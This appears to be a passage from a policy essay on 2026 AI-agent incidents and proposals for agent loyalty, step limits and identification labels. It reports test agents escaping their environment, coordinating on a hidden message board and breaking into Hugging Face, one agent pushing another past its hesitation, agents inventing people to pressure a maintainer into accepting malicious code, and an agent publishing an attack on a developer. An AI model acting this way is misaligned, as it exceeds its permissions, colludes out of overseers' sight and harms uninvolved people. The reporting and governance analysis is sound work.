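The first change was that ordinary people began using agents that could act through their personal accounts. In November 2025 the developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free personal agent that handles calendars and email, and according to *Agents Unleashed* it became a sensation early the next year. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave it access to his text messages. The agent then sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The harm was small, but Boyd was a normal user at home, and the agent came from one programmer's project rather than a large platform.

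Moltbook, a social network for such agents, looked like the crowd of interacting machines that Zittrain had predicted. Krebs on Security (2026) reported more than 1.5 million registered agents in under a week and over 100,000 messages, or only about one message for every fifteen agents. 404 Media found that much of the activity came from people pretending to be AI, and LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes the agents' poor security as a more pressing problem than anything they posted. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents become dangerous in groups.

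Much better evidence came in July, when OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult hacking problems, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of their test environment, shared information on an unauthorized message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000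 messages and files.

This is a serious case of latitude. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Most of the agents already had the right answer but continued because they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. Masnick objects to calling such agents rogue, since they did what people had asked and pursued a goal by any means necessary. That is a fair point about blame, but Zittrain feared that agents would pursue goals in this way.

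The agents also affected one another, as the trading programs had in 2010. One agent noted in its written reasoning that OpenAI had not asked it to attack an outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The incident also supports the point about ownership, partly in a way Zittrain had not described, because it shows that a problem can go unowned inside a single company. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests, announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it with its own models only on July 20. METR now wants companies to track such events systematically, which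 would be easier than compiling an inventory of agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 of them.

At the end of July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

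AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were sound. One agent left accounts and materials behind, and later agents found and used them. This is the closest thing so far to Zittrain's space junk, although AISI and the code-hosting site GitHub cleaned it up.

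Persistence has the least evidence behind it. OpenClaw can wake its agents on a schedule, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that agents on Moltbook fetched new instructions from the site about every four hours. Fortune (2026) reported in February that agents sold as "always-on" still needed constant watching. That had changed by July, when OpenAI's agents worked for days before a security alert exposed them. Even so, OpenAI ran the computers and could shut them down, and AISI stopped all its tests within an hour of its own alert.

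The nearest real case to the $500 curse happened in February and was milder. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that the agent responded by publishing an attack on him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy, and that it was still active on GitHub while nobody admitted to owning it. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and, according to The Decoder, apologized and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. The case was milder because the agent, despite having plenty of latitude and reach, published an angry article rather than hounding someone for years, and its owner was still around.

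No known AI agent has yet done serious harm after its owner abandoned it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that little is known about how continuously running agents fail. Without an inventory of agents, an abandoned one would be hard to recognize. Simpler software shows that such harm is plausible. Zittrain began the interview with the Morris worm of 1988, which spread much further across the early internet than its student author intended. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still infecting computers more than a decade later, long after its makers had stopped using it.

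## His proposed rules for agents: loyalty, expiry and identification

Near the end of the Lawfare interview, Frazier asked for at least one solution, and Zittrain offered three. He said agents should be loyal to the people who use them, stop after a set number of steps unless a person renews them, and carry a label that shows they are agents. He sketched each idea in a minute or two, and others have since worked out versions in much more detail.

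### Loyalty

Zittrain wanted people to take the word "agent" in its legal sense. A human agent, such as a broker, has to put the client's lawful interests first, and a broker who picks retirement investments for the commissions breaks that duty. He expected the same conflict of interest in AI agents because many would be free and their makers would have to earn money from someone other than the user.

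His model was the information fiduciary, an idea from the law professor Jack Balkin that Zittrain has also worked on. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) summarizes their proposal as requiring online platforms to accept duties to users like those of doctors and lawyers, and barring them from using people's data to abuse their trust. Goodman adds that a disloyal agent can do more harm than an advertisement.

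Suppose a free shopping agent has to buy a coffee maker, and two shops sell the same model. One charges $80 and pays the agent's developer nothing, while the other charges $92 and pays the developer a 10% commission. A loyal agent would buy from the first shop. If the agent picks the second, the user pays $12 more, the developer earns $9.20, and the user probably won't notice. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can build in such a preference through instructions and software connections that the user never sees.

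DeMott, the agency-law scholar, thinks agency law is the wrong source for such duties. As Mik explains, DeMott's 2026 article treats agency as a continuing relationship between two persons who consent to it. The agent is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own, and software has none. Agency law also includes rules that people who want to apply it to AI agents may not want. For example, it treats a principal as knowing the relevant facts that the agent knows, so a shopper whose agent had read a safety recall might be unable to claim ignorance of it.

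This is a good argument against treating software as if it could owe duties to anyone. It is a weaker argument against the information fiduciary, which places its duties on companies. A legislature can forbid the maker of a shopping agent from profiting at the user's expense, whatever the agent's legal status. Without such a law, courts may struggle. The Regulatory Review reports that the law professor Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent that supposedly works for someone else, and existing agency law has no category for them.

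Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, released in June, would create duties of this kind. An agent acting for a user on a large platform could not benefit itself to the user's detriment or cause the user foreseeable harm. The draft words these duties as the agent's own, which is the habit DeMott criticizes, but it also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. Users could not waive the duties. Ordinary agency law lets a client accept a conflict of interest after full disclosure, but few people read the terms of a free app, so the stricter rule makes sense. However, providers might have to charge for agents that are now free, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the bill to push them toward subscriptions and flat fees.

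A loyalty rule would be harder to enforce than to pass. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on AI agents. Goodman notes that an agent may have to guess how its user weighs price against quality or ethics, and that an honest mistake can be hard to tell from favoritism. If the $92 shop delivers a day sooner, the maker can say the agent thought the user was in a hurry. Regulators could avoid this dispute by banning commissions from sellers, since they can trace a payment without knowing what the user wanted, but a ban would not catch a platform whose agent favors the platform's own products.

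Mark Nottingham, who works on web standards, thinks the role of an AI agent needs defining. In *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, Nottingham (2026) compares agents with web browsers. A browser represents its user by limiting what each website can do on the user's computer, but it also behaves predictably for websites. Standards bodies settle these trade-offs in public, and people can switch browsers if they dislike the result. Nobody has settled what an AI agent may do for either side, so users have little assurance that it works for them, and websites can't tell what it will do with their data. A duty of loyalty would let users sue someone after a betrayal. Nottingham's approach might prevent more betrayals, because an agent with a standard set of permissions would have fewer ways to act against its user.

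In a 2025 conversation with the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, which the Berkman Klein Center posted, Zittrain also asked what agents owe the people they talk to and what they owe "to society at large." Loyalty answers only the first question, because an agent can be entirely loyal to its buyer and still harm others, as the imagined $500 harassment bot would. Zittrain's definition does allow a limit, since it covers only the principal's *lawful* interests. Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors, whose article The Regulatory Review summarizes, would build that limit into agents for high-stakes work by having them refuse illegal actions even when these would advance the user's goals.

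### Expiry

Zittrain took the idea of expiry from time to live (TTL), a counter in each internet packet. Packets travel from router to router, and the counter keeps them from circulating forever if a mistake in the routers' settings sends them in a circle.

1. The sending computer writes a starting number into an 8-bit field, which can hold at most 255. Many computers start at 64.
2. Each router lowers the number by one before passing the packet on.
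3. A router that brings the number to zero drops the packet and usually sends an error message back to the sender.

Zittrain mentioned "256 hops or whatever", though the field's maximum is 255. He proposed a similar limit for agents, which would pause after a certain number of steps until a person revived them. Some kinds of agents would get more steps than others. A label would show the limit, so anyone who met an agent with a million steps could wonder what it was for.

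With a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that checks the price of a flight once an hour would run for almost 42 days. A harassment bot that posted 100 messages a day would stop after ten days, and its buyer would have to renew it more than 360 times to keep it going for ten years. Expiry works best in cases like this, because a buyer who had forgotten the grudge would not renew the bot. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches a course on AI agents with Zittrain at Harvard Law School, calls forgotten agents stray dogs.

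A step is much harder to define than a hop, which on the internet is one router passing on one packet. An agent might write a short program that sends a million messages, and run it as a single step. A trading agent could use up 1,000 steps in a second, while a slow but harmful agent could take years. The most workable unit is probably an action that reaches someone else, such as a payment, a post or a login, because the recipient can count it too.

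Enforcement is the biggest weakness in the comparison. A router belongs to someone other than the sender, and its owner has a reason to drop lost packets, which waste capacity. An agent often runs on a computer controlled by the agent's owner. A company that sells access to a model could count the agent's requests, but an owner who runs a freely available model at home could remove the counter. In *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026), Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at the Berkman Klein Center, lists what a forced shutdown would require. Someone would have to trace the harm to an agent, find the hardware and the person responsible, and have the power to switch the hardware off. Joseph adds that the agent might be running abroad, on hacked machines, or on anonymous servers paid for in cryptocurrency.

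A more practical method is to let the agent's access expire. A bank or email provider could issue a permission that lapses after 30 days or 1,000 actions. The agent might keep running, but it could no longer spend money or send mail from that account. Warner's draft requires permissions that users can revoke, but expiry also protects users who forget to revoke them. Neither revocation nor expiry helps against an agent using stolen passwords.

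An agent could also restart itself or start another. TTL doesn't prevent this even for packets, since a sender whose packet disappears can send a new one. Passing the remaining count on to copies is not enough. Suppose an agent with 20 steps uses one to launch two copies with 19 steps each, and each copy does the same. Together they take 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 (1,048,575) steps. To stay within the original limit, the copies would have to split the remaining steps between them, and whoever kept count would need to know which agent had started which. Warner's draft would forbid an agent from handing its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. A court could enforce that rule, but the rule does not stop a program from copying itself.

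Renewal could become another prompt that people click through, like the one in Zittrain's dancing hamster example. Owners could also write a script to renew their agents automatically. Because one agent can give another approval, as in the OpenAI incident, a system would need a way to check that the renewal came from a person.

Stopping an agent can cause harm too. Losing one packet does almost no damage, but an agent that pauses halfway through paying a company's staff leaves some of them unpaid. Permissions should therefore expire between tasks where possible, with a warning beforehand.

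### Identification

Zittrain's label would be a wrapper around the data that agents send over the network. It would mark the data as coming from an agent, or going to one, and provide a way to reach the person or program behind it. He compared it to a license plate, which lets a driver who has been cut off report the other car to the authorities without learning who was driving it.

He presented this as a complement to proposals by Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and others to identify the running agent itself. Chan and co-authors develop that approach in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which calls for shared systems outside the agents that can tie their actions to a responsible person. They argue that even when an agent is well trained, a stranger can't be sure anyone will answer for it if its user orders something illegal. An identifier for each agent can carry more information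 than Zittrain's wrapper, such as which model the agent uses, but the wrapper would reach everyone who receives the agent's messages.

The most detailed design comes from Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) in AI Frontiers. It came out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield held in August 2026, not Zittrain's own workshops earlier that year. An agent's owner would register the agent with a third party and receive pseudonymous "pairwise" identifiers, meaning that the agent shows a different one to each business it deals with.

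If an agent books every table at a restaurant for a Saturday night and nobody turns up, the restaurant has the agent's identifier but not the owner's name. It can complain to the registry, but a neutral third party holds the sensitive records and would release the name only through due process of law. The theater next door has a different identifier for the same agent, so the two businesses can't compare records to track the owner. This protects privacy better than a real license plate, which shows the same number everywhere.

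Businesses could also choose how much to check. A shop might ignore an agent's identity for a small order, while a bank could ask for its registered profile, which would list its model, provider and permissions. Weinstock similarly suggests that a banking site could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar.

All these designs depend on people using the labels, and malicious owners won't. Zittrain hoped that unlabeled agents would attract suspicion, but this can work only once most other agents have labels. For now, identifying itself as an AI can put an agent at a disadvantage. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, reports that Amazon has barred AI agents from its storefront data and that eBay has banned "buy-for-me agents". According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), many sites can't tell useful agents from harmful bots, so they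 block anything that looks automated. An agent can get past such blocks by passing for a person. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, recounts that Amazon has accused the AI company Perplexity of this kind of disguise because its Comet browser identifies itself as Google's Chrome.

To encourage labels, Zittrain suggested a cap on liability. If a labeled agent caused $1 million of damage and the cap were $100,000, the people responsible would pay at most $100,000. The victim would bear the other $900,000 unless insurance or a public fund covered it, and owners would have less reason to be careful. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry with a similar incentive but adds a safeguard from company law. Owners of companies normally risk only what they have invested, but courts can "pierce the veil" and make them pay personally if they abuse that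 protection. A cap for agents would need a similar exception, at least for reckless owners.

Warner's draft would instead reward registration with access. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to admit registered agents on fair terms and could turn away unregistered ones. Access is probably a stronger reason to register a shopping agent than a cap on damages that may never arise, but it would give a harasser no reason to register.

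Labels also create new problems for people who don't use agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people may have to keep proving that they are human, and that central registries could expose sensitive information. An article in the JOLT Digest argues that relying on central registries would give a few gatekeepers power over which agents may act online, and argues instead for credentials that work across many systems.

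Warner's draft would make the Federal Trade Commission the gatekeeper, with the power to remove a provider from the registry. Goodman points out that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, so a president could put pressure on the registry. The draft also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so they must register before the agent may use a platform's official interface. A simple self-declaration may be enough, which would keep the burden on hobbyists small.

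### Workshops, standards and law

Zittrain and his colleagues raised these questions at two workshops in early 2026. On February 9, the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, from regulation, or from the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols. For one session, a participant made the Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026), a video-game-style map of the competing protocols.

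The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) followed on March 9 and 10. Its questions were how closely agents should be tethered to their creators, whether they should have license plates, and how much anonymity those plates should allow. The Center says participants left with actionable ideas, but its summaries of both events list questions and no agreed standard.

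Engineers have built several of the parts. By September 2026, according to Komaitis and Chowdhury, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, had a system for granting permissions. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now under the Linux Foundation, was meant to let agents from different vendors find and work with one another. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, was receiving proposals to tie an agent's identity to the authority someone had given it. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that these projects will work together technically without any agreement on who is accountable.

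Accountability also affects whether the liability cap could work, because a cap is worth little to companies that expect to pay nothing anyway. US law has long shielded social media platforms from most claims over what their users post. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, in April 2026, Zittrain said he thought AI companies would have trouble using the same defense, since a model's output "originates from the company, after all". He predicted that they would say full liability made their models too expensive to run. A Munich court has taken a similar view of AI output. Moody reports that it temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, because those summaries were Google's own content.

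Several laws in force by December 2026 require disclosure of AI systems in some situations. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These laws don't require agents to expire or to carry an identifier that leads back to their owner. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, and neither provides for labels on individual agents.

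Warner introduced his bill in the Senate on July 21, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who pays when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorized. If someone asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it chooses one far more expensive than they expected, the label would show whose agent made the booking, but the user, the hotel and the agent's maker could still argue over who should pay.
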